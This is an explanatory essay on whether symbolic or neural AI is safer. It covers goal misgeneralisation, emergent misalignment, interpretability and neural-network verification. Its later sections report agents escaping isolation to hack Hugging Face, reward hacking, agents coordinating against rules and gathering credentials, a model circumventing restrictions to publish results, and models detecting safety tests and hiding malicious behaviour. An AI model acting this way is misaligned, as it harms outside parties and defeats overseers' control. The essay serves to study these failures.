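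On three blocks, the network's main trouble was picking blocks up and putting them down, not planning. The game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds independently 87% of the time, the robot will finish 38% of its games, and at 99% it will finish 93%. These figures are close to the actual 34% and 95%, although the assumption of independence is only rough because the network's failures came mostly in the first few moves. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to inaccurate movements. Giving π0 a perfect plan made it worse, possibly because it had partly memorised the whole three-block game and lost that advantage when it had to follow separate instructions.

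The four-block result is better evidence for symbolic methods. Both versions of π0 seemed to start the three-block game, moving the top block to the right-hand area instead of the middle one. The version with a plan did this even though its plan specified the middle area. The hybrid's planner computed a longer plan for the fourth block.

Lorang, Lu and colleagues describe how the hybrid learns in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. A person labels each demonstrated skill and compares pictures to say which demonstrations start or end in the same situation, but doesn't write the rules of the game or the list of possible actions. The labels and comparisons produce a map of situations and the moves between them. An existing symbolic solver then finds the simplest set of rules that would generate the map, and an existing planner uses these rules.

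The method assumes that the map is complete and free of errors, so it treats any missing move as impossible. This is how the solver can discover that a large block may not go on a small one. The solver infers this rule from a division of the world into situations, which people supplied. Making that division was the hard part of symbolic AI in the past. Lorang and colleagues hope that large pretrained networks will eventually take over the labelling and matching.

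The gain was smaller in tests on a real robot. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a system that breaks an instruction into steps and feeds the current step to a network that produces the movements. In 100 trials on a real arm, the system succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for a network without the symbolic plan. Planning helped here, unlike in the Tufts study, so its benefit seems to depend largely on how well the network has learned to follow the steps.

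In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus takes the Tufts study as vindicating both Apple's puzzle experiments and hybrids. The claim about Apple goes too far, because the models in Apple's experiments wrote down wrong moves, while π0 mostly mishandled the blocks. He is more careful about hybrids, conceding that the Tufts system is "purpose-built" and that hybrids are "just a starting point".

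### What counts as a hybrid

In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that the industry had adopted hybrids without admitting it, because both language models did better when they could run code in Python, which is a symbolic system.

The usual reply is that using tools doesn't make a neural network a hybrid, just as using a calculator doesn't make a person one, because the network does all the important work. It learned in training when to call a tool, what code to write and how to interpret the result. The Python interpreter runs the code but contains no knowledge of the problem.

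The dispute is partly about what "hybrid" means. If the term is broad enough to include a language model that runs Python, Marcus is right that hybrids have succeeded. But then their success is not evidence against Sutton, who objects to hand-crafted knowledge and has no reason to object to a network that learns to use a general-purpose tool.

A more useful test is to remove the symbolic part and see what the network can still do. AlphaGo Zero played drastically worse without its search. In Apple's experiments, models that couldn't use code failed to finish an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which a short program can solve. But models have solved math olympiad problems without a formal prover, and OpenAI says its 2025 model used no tools. This evidence suggests that symbolic parts help most with long, exact procedures and with checking, but it doesn't show that networks need them for reasoning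 in general.

Scientific American quotes Yann LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. His reason is probably that gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, while a rule either applies or doesn't. Logic tensor networks, another kind of hybrid, handle this by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Models that call tools such as Python avoid the problem, because reinforcement learning can reward them for a good result without computing a gradient through the tool.

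The ambiguity also affects a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that supporters of hybrids like to cite. Scientific American reports that most respondents doubted neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence and thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary. The association's March 2025 report also includes a differently worded result, that 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Someone could give that answer while expecting a new type of neural network to succeed.

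All these answers predate the gold-level olympiad results and most of the progress on ARC. A respondent who considers a chatbot with a Python interpreter a hybrid could also have said no to "neural networks alone" while expecting AGI to come from systems much like those companies were already selling.

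## Why are goals hard to set in a trained network?

A language model's trained weights determine what it uses a tool like Python for, whether or not the combination counts as a hybrid. Nobody wrote a goal into those weights, so critics argue that we can't be sure what goal the model has learned. The claim that explicit designs would be safer starts from this problem.

### From an unreadable lender to an unknown goal

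Bostrom and Yudkowsky give an early version of the argument in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter. They imagine a bank using a program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program isn't given applicants' race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

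If a program that rates people is a complicated neural network, finding out why it gave someone a low rating may be nearly impossible. It would be easier with a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, or a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how some facts change the probability of others. With either of these, an auditor might discover that the program marks down people who have lived in poor areas.

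Decision trees and Bayesian networks can also learn from data, so the contrast is not between learned and hand-written programs. A tree trained on the bank's records could pick up the same bias, but the auditor would have a better chance of finding it. However, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, notes that the most powerful methods are often among the least transparent.

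The bank example is about bias, and the link to goals comes from a different argument in the same chapter, about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, because a program limited to moves they could have chosen themselves would have played no better than they did. They could still be confident that its moves would tend towards a win, because they had built it to search for winning positions. A general intelligence would act in many situations its engineers had never imagined, so they couldn't check its behaviour case by case and would have to verify "what the system is trying to do".

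Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't apply that point to neural networks directly. When they ask which kinds of AI might keep predictable goals while improving themselves, they favor Bayesian methods over genetic algorithms, and they call even this preference controversial. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case against neural networks in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it" (quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*). MIRI's *The Problem* argues more technically that developers can't put a particular inner property into a network or verify that it is there, and can only train on behaviour they can observe.

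Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A general system will meet situations that nobody foresaw, and its safety there depends on what it aims at.
2. Training selects a network's weights by how the network behaves on the training examples. Nobody writes the aims in.
3. Different aims can produce the same behaviour on those examples.
4. Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to tell which aims they encode.
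5. Therefore, developers cannot be sure that a capable network has the aims they intended.

A trained network's opacity makes a wrong aim hard to notice before the network acts on it, though it doesn't cause the aim to be wrong. The argument that goals are hard to set would fail if training examples could rule out every aim but the intended one, or if researchers could determine the aim from the network's weights.

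The conclusion is also fairly modest. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, according to Lawfare, and hold that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Their argument also requires that training will usually produce the wrong aims and that the resulting system would have the power to act on them. *Understanding AI*'s reviewer agrees that people can't reliably train a network to have the aims they want, but thinks their book wildly overestimates the power that intelligence brings.

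Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint has some force, because MIRI's main support for the claim about wrong aims is an analogy with evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. The analogy shows that a selection process can miss its target, but not how often gradient descent does. The word "grown" can also mislead. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, points out that researchers know some things about how language models work, and developers choose the data and rewards, which gives them more control than evolution had.

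### From an intention to behaviour

Suppose a company wants an assistant that solves its customers' problems. No program can directly measure whether a problem has gone away, so the company rewards conversations that customers rate highly. But the assistant may be able to get a high rating without solving anything, perhaps by promising a refund that will never arrive. Getting the reward in a way the designers didn't intend is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

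Next, training adjusts the weights to make highly rated conversations more likely. In most of these conversations, the assistant both solved the problem and pleased the customer. A network that aims to please people therefore receives about as much reward as one that aims to solve problems. Training has no way to select for the aim the company intended, so this is another point where the network's aim can differ from it.

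Then a customer asks about a problem that has no solution. An assistant that aims to solve problems should admit this, while one that aims to please should say something comforting. The two aims led to the same answers throughout training, and the answers differ only now that the company has deployed the assistant.

MIRI, like much of the field, calls choosing the right goal "outer alignment" and getting the chosen goal into the system "inner alignment". It regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem, since even a perfect reward would not be enough if the network could learn a different goal from it.

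### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard demonstration that this can happen, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a small network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

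Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

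The failure can be hard to see from scores alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A single unit like the one in the lending example shows how an agent can learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. Suppose it scores places in the level by how worthwhile they are to reach:

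z = b + w₁ × (coin) + w₂ × (end of level)

In training, the coin and the end of the level always appear together. Say the coin registers as 1 and the end of the level, which is easier to detect, registers as 2. Corrections are proportional to the input, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ is always twice w₁. Training might finish at b = −3, w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 2.4, which gives these probabilities that a place is worth reaching:

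| Place | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | 3 | 95% |
| Neither | −3 | 5% |
| Coin somewhere else | −1.8 | 14% |
| End of the level, no coin | 1.8 | 86% |

Only the top two rows occur in training, and the unit gets both right. Training determined the combined effect of the two inputs, and most of that effect came from the easier one. The real agent has many layers, so this is only a sketch, but it matches Langosco and colleagues' expectation that networks tend to learn substitutes that are simpler or more frequent than the intended goal.

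The sketch also suggests a remedy, which is to include training examples where the coin and the end of the level appear separately. If the unit is trained on one coin away from the end (right answer 1) and then one end without a coin (right answer 0), two corrections with a step size of 1 change the probabilities to 27% for the coin alone and 12% for the empty end. In the real game, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

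This is encouraging, but it works only if the designers know which two things they need to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in the training specified whether the colour or the shape mattered.

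In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. Langosco and colleagues then made keys so plentiful that the extra ones were useless. The agent still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

### A lesson about code that spread

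Language models learn from far more varied material than the CoinRun agent did, so a single coincidence like the position of a coin should matter less. But training them on one subject can change their behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues discovered an extreme case in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained a well-behaved language model further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

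The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The code had hardly changed, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

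One explanation is that the examples are evidence about the sort of author who would write them, and training shifts the model towards that sort of author on every subject. Nadaf tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an introduction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Before any harmful training, switching between the introductions changed the model's internal numbers in a similar way across four unrelated subjects.

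Blocking this pattern throughout a harmful training run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, so the model apparently had a reckless character available before it was trained on bad examples.

This evidence calls for caution. Nadaf studied one fairly small model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. The security-course version didn't help in Nadaf's own runs, where models trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for models trained on the plain insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation: narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026)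 describe the misalignment as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They used the model's internal activity before the extra training to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers.

Either explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to set goals one at a time, the way a lender edits written rules. But the spread from one subject to others could also be useful. If a few thousand bad examples can make a model worse on every subject, a few thousand good ones might improve it on subjects that nobody thought to cover.

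### What OpenAI reported in 2026

Researchers designed both kinds of experiment to produce a failure, but OpenAI has since described failures that it did not plan. In July 2026, during tests of its models' hacking skills, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its August 26 account, OpenAI attributes much of this to reward hacking, because the agents were looking for solutions to their test problems.

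Training had made this more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common as the run went on. Training then reinforced these attempts. Rewarding the right result also rewards forbidden ways of getting it, unless something detects them.

The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on a message board they had improvised against OpenAI's rules. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going for days because they assumed, in their written reasoning, that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra intrusion gained them nothing.

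Some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This looks a lot like the agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need. OpenAI believes the improvised communication came from training that allowed agents to work together, so a behaviour that was acceptable in training carried over to a setting where it wasn't.

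OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which a model received conflicting instructions while improving the training of a small language model for a public benchmark. Its user had told it to post the results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them. The model got around the restrictions meant to prevent publication and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents.

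These incidents are less clear evidence than CoinRun. The agents' task in the July tests was to break into software, and they had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Their behaviour mostly fits a short-sighted pursuit of a score rather than the kind of lasting ambition Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of training in the preceding weeks is therefore OpenAI's own.

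A model can evidently represent a rule accurately without the rule controlling what it does. The agents could state the limits they were crossing. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and then went back to the goal of finding a solution.

### Instructions and written constitutions

Defenders of neural networks can reply that these are exceptions, and that developers already steer language models quite well with words. Nobody could tell the CoinRun agent to get the coin because it didn't understand language, but a language model trained on many kinds of instruction can usually follow a new one without any change to its weights. *Understanding AI*'s reviewer argues that people can already change a model's behaviour through prompts or further training, so if one copy went wrong, they could probably set up other copies to help defend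 against it.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave in general. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. In the method Anthropic described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and revises it, and then trains on the revised answers. The model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

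A constitution narrows the gap between the intention and the reward, since several pages of principles can express much more than a customer's rating. Anyone can read it and object to it, as they can with the three lending rules. But while a rule-based lender executes its rules directly, a constitution affects a network's weights only through the examples and rewards that developers produce with it. The network could therefore still learn an aim that only coincides with the principles in training. Putting the document in the prompt lets the model consult the rules when it acts, but this may not be enough, since the July agents could see their limits too.

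The defenders' most practical argument comes from OpenAI's experience with the benchmark model. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI then added a monitoring system, restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. If forgetting caused part of the trouble, part of what looks like a wrong goal is an ordinary defect that developers can fix. But OpenAI gives no figure for the improvement, and its report covers only limited internal use.

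Nadaf's experiment included a model with ordinary instruction training, though it dates from 2024 and is far smaller than today's leading models. Before any harmful training, it gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate would very probably be below 1%, but they weren't fully independent because they came from only eight questions.

Training produced this good behaviour, but it was tested only on familiar sorts of question. The CoinRun agent also did well in familiar conditions, but not after the coin was moved.

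## Can the inside of a trained network be read or verified?

To find out what the CoinRun agent had learned, someone had to think of moving the coin. If researchers could read an agent's aims from its weights, they wouldn't have to guess the right test in advance. They have tried to avoid this guesswork through interpretability, which means explaining what a network's internal numbers represent, and formal verification, which means proving that its outputs stay within stated limits.

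A developer can print every weight in a model and record what every unit does with a given prompt. But Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, admits that it doesn't understand how its models do most of the things they do.

### Why one unit has several meanings

Most units in a language model respond to odd mixtures of things. If each unit stood for one thing, reading the network would be fairly easy. The leading explanation for these mixtures is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a pattern across several units. This works because only a few concepts matter at any one time.

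Two units can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own pair of values:

- Paris: (1, 0)
- Sarcasm: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Python code: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit can detect a concept by multiplying the current values by that concept's pair and adding the results. When only Paris is present, this gives 1 for Paris and −0.5 for the other two, which a unit that turns negative totals into zero removes. When Paris and sarcasm are both present, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each of those two concepts gives 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. The network can work well like this, but someone looking only at the first unit can't tell sarcasm from Python code, because both set it to −0.5.

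A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a second network, which researchers train on the values inside the first. It converts those values into a much longer list of features and then rebuilds the original values from the list. Its loss is roughly

(error in the rebuilt values)² + λ × (total activity of the features)

The second term pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how strongly. In the example above, a good solution would have three features, one for each concept. For a large model, there can be millions of features, and researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it. They have no known set of correct features to compare against, so they can't be sure that these features are the concepts the model uses.

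### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing*, one of two related studies that Anthropic published in 2025, describes a way to find out how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't explain. The researchers build a "replacement model" by substituting more readable components for some of the original layers. They run a prompt through it and draw a graph of which features contributed to which others, and how much. The graph is only a hypothesis, so they alter features inside the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

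The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might work out the state first. The graph has a step for Texas between the two cities, which a memorised link would not include. If the graph is right, replacing Texas with California at that step should change the answer to Sacramento, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. When the researchers made this replacement, the model answered "Sacramento".

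The answer alone couldn't have shown which explanation was right, since both lead to Austin. An agent's behavior can likewise fit more than one goal, so tracing provides the right sort of evidence about its goals. But tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The original method also didn't explain why the model attends to one earlier word rather than another, which for many prompts is the most important part of the computation.

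### A simple classifier does better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical safety task, detecting prompts from users who intend harm. These included prompts with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals.

The team compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a single unit like the one in the lending example, but with the model's internal values as input instead of an applicant's file. They trained on about 4,000 labelled prompts and tested on a separate set with different jailbreaks.

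The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstructed values instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

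The team did find the features useful for spotting flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar benefits from simpler methods. Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

This was a setback for one method but good news for monitoring, because linear probes work well and need little compute. However, to train a probe, someone has to know what to look for and supply labelled examples of it. A probe for harmful intent is easy to train because people can recognise harmful requests, but nobody could train one for an aim they hadn't thought of. Sparse autoencoders were attractive largely because they might find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

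### Networks with most of their connections removed

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily take part in many different computations.

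The team then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the sparse network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. The network still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers froze everything else at its average value.

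A second circuit is better evidence that the researchers understood the network. To determine whether a Python list should end with one bracket or two, it averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This average gets weaker as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the network would close a very long nested list with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Anyone worried about hidden goals would like to find failures this way, by reading the network.

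Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to use. At that rate, training Olmo 3, which cost $2.75 million, would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion, and a commercial system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train would cost at least tens of billions. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement but think these networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small networks, three circuits picked for their apparent simplicity each took about a day of work to analyze.

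They suggest using sparse networks to study ordinary ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a way to translate between their internal values. When they changed the quotation-mark value in the sparse network and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. They hope to do the same for narrow but important subjects such as deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the surviving weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary networks.

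### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to look inside ordinary models that requires fewer resources. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal state into a list of words. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the internal values would affect the words the model might produce next or later. They average this over 1,000 prompts, so the result reflects what the values generally lead the model to say rather than how it used them in one text. They can then apply the average to any new state to see which words score highest.

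While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for instance, the lens detected "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of representations that the lens detects. They also applied the lens to two models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. In one, which exploited biases in the system that scored its answers, the lens detected "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, it detected "secretly" and "trick".

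In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's internal representations, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Suppressing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test had missed. This is a serious problem for relying on behavioural tests alone, and a good argument for examining the model's internals.

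A training experiment supports the idea that these representations affect behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in similar situations without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

This is probably the most encouraging result so far for reading a model's aims, but the reading is far from complete. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers already knew what was wrong with the two misbehaving models, so they could recognise the relevant words. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, it could still chat normally and recall simple facts but lost more complex reasoning.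 A bad habit that needs no reasoning, like running to the end of the level, might therefore never show up in the lens.

The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is another useful but imperfect window on what it is doing.

### Proving limits instead of reading meanings

Formal verification aims to prove that for every input in some range, the output meets a stated condition. It doesn't require anyone to know what the units mean. For the single lending unit, the proof is short. The score is 8 − 20 × (debt) − 9 × (missed payments), so if debt is above 0.4 the score is below zero, and missed payments can only lower it. The unit will therefore never approve anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, including applicants it was never tested on.

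Hidden layers make this harder. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A very small network with two of these units could compute

y = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), for x between −1 and 1

Only one unit can be active at a time, so y is the absolute value of x and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose we want a program to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to calculate interval bounds, the lowest and highest values each unit could have, one layer at a time. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

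Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0. If x is at most 0, the first unit is 0. In both cases y is between 0 and 1, and the cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. But each additional unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Twenty such units can require about a million cases, and 300 about 10^90.

The best tools need less splitting because they use lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) is never above (x + 1) / 2, and max(−x, 0) is never above (1 − x) / 2. When the program adds these two limits, x cancels out and leaves 1, so it can prove the claim without splitting. In larger networks, the bounds from these lines are usually not exact. The program then splits one uncertain unit, calculates new bounds for both cases, and repeats this wherever the bounds are still too loose. This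 procedure is called branch and bound.

### Why no method is always fast

Deciding whether any input can make a network of rectified linear units break a given limit is NP-complete. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on that input, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast solutions to many other hard problems. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

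One of those hard problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can check this condition:

max(C − A − B, 0)

The unit gives 1 if C is true and the other two are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit for each condition can count the broken conditions. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but two extra units for each variable can detect and exclude these. The total can then be zero exactly when all the conditions can hold together. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks built on this principle. The organisers use the benchmark to check that verification programs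 give correct answers.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every network is hard to verify. Symbolic programs can also involve NP-complete problems, such as 3-SAT, which is a problem in logic.

### What the 2026 competition covered

The competition took place in July 2026 with 13 programs. Its tasks give a good idea of what verification can currently attempt:

| Network | Parameters | Typical property |
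|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | about 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision warnings | about 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions for given flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

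The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The success rate is impressive, but most of the networks were small. VGGNet16, by far the largest, accounted for only 18 cases. The vision transformers had to be limited to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 230 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than 400,000 times as many as the vision transformers. The leading commercial models are almost certainly larger still.

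Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less capable. One set of networks in the competition had learned to label small pictures. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale labelled 84% of pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep the correct label under any such change. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, these figures were 57% and 35%. A wider network was also harder to verify. With changes of up to 2 steps, the program couldn't settle 14.3% of its cases in 1,000 seconds, compared with 6.6% for the narrower version.

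A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. One of the leading programs, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one. Many programs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check. Such checks may become more important as AI writes more of the verification software. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

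### Why "harmless" is a different kind of property

Even if verification were a million times faster, a developer couldn't use it to prove that a language model is harmless, because a verifier needs the property stated mathematically, as conditions on the network's numerical inputs and outputs. A lending rule such as "never approve anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income" meets this requirement, but "treat applicants fairly" doesn't until someone defines fairness in numbers.

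Harm is even harder to define this way, because it depends on things outside the network. The same paragraph about the lethal dose of a medicine could help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone commit a murder, so no condition on the tokens alone can separate the two cases. A developer could train a second network to score how harmful a text is and try to prove that the score always stays low. But the proof would apply only to the score, which could differ from the real harm.

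The range of inputs is also a problem. The image properties usually cover small changes to one picture, so a proof about one photograph of a road sign doesn't apply to another. A proof that a language model is harmless would have to cover every prompt anyone might write.

The sentence filters come closest to this goal. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units uses them to put the sentence into one of two classes. The designers reworded a sentence in many ways, converted each version into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then tried to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the right label.

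That guarantee covers only the small network, which Ladner and colleagues note could screen the inputs to a larger model. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and an unusual rewording could fall outside the box. It also doesn't cover the larger model's output after a prompt has passed the filter, which is one reason some researchers would rather verify a system's outputs than the network itself.

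## Would a symbolic system be easier to read at the same scale?

Developers could check a network's outputs, or they could instead use a system that learns readable rules, so that nobody has to decode billions of weights. The three lending rules are easier to read than a language model, but they are also far smaller, and a person wrote them. A fair comparison needs a symbolic system that learns from examples, as a network does, and does a job of similar size. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a symbolic method that learns from examples, though so far mainly where the data already comes as tidy symbols.

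### Learning a rule from four people

An ILP system takes background facts and examples, and searches for logical rules that fit them. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce the method with four people:

| Person | Happy? | Enjoys Lego? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | Lego builder |
| Bob | no | no | Lego builder |
| Claire | no | yes | estate agent |
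| Dave | no | no | estate agent |

The jobs and the liking for Lego are the background facts. Alice is a positive example of a happy person, and the other three are negative examples. The system has to find a rule that, together with the facts, implies that Alice is happy without implying it of anyone else. One way to search is to start with a rule that is too general and narrow it:

1. Everyone is happy. (This is wrong about Bob, Claire and Dave.)
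2. Lego builders are happy. (This is still wrong about Bob.)
3. Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy. (This is right about all four.)

In the notation of logic programs, the learned rule is

happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)

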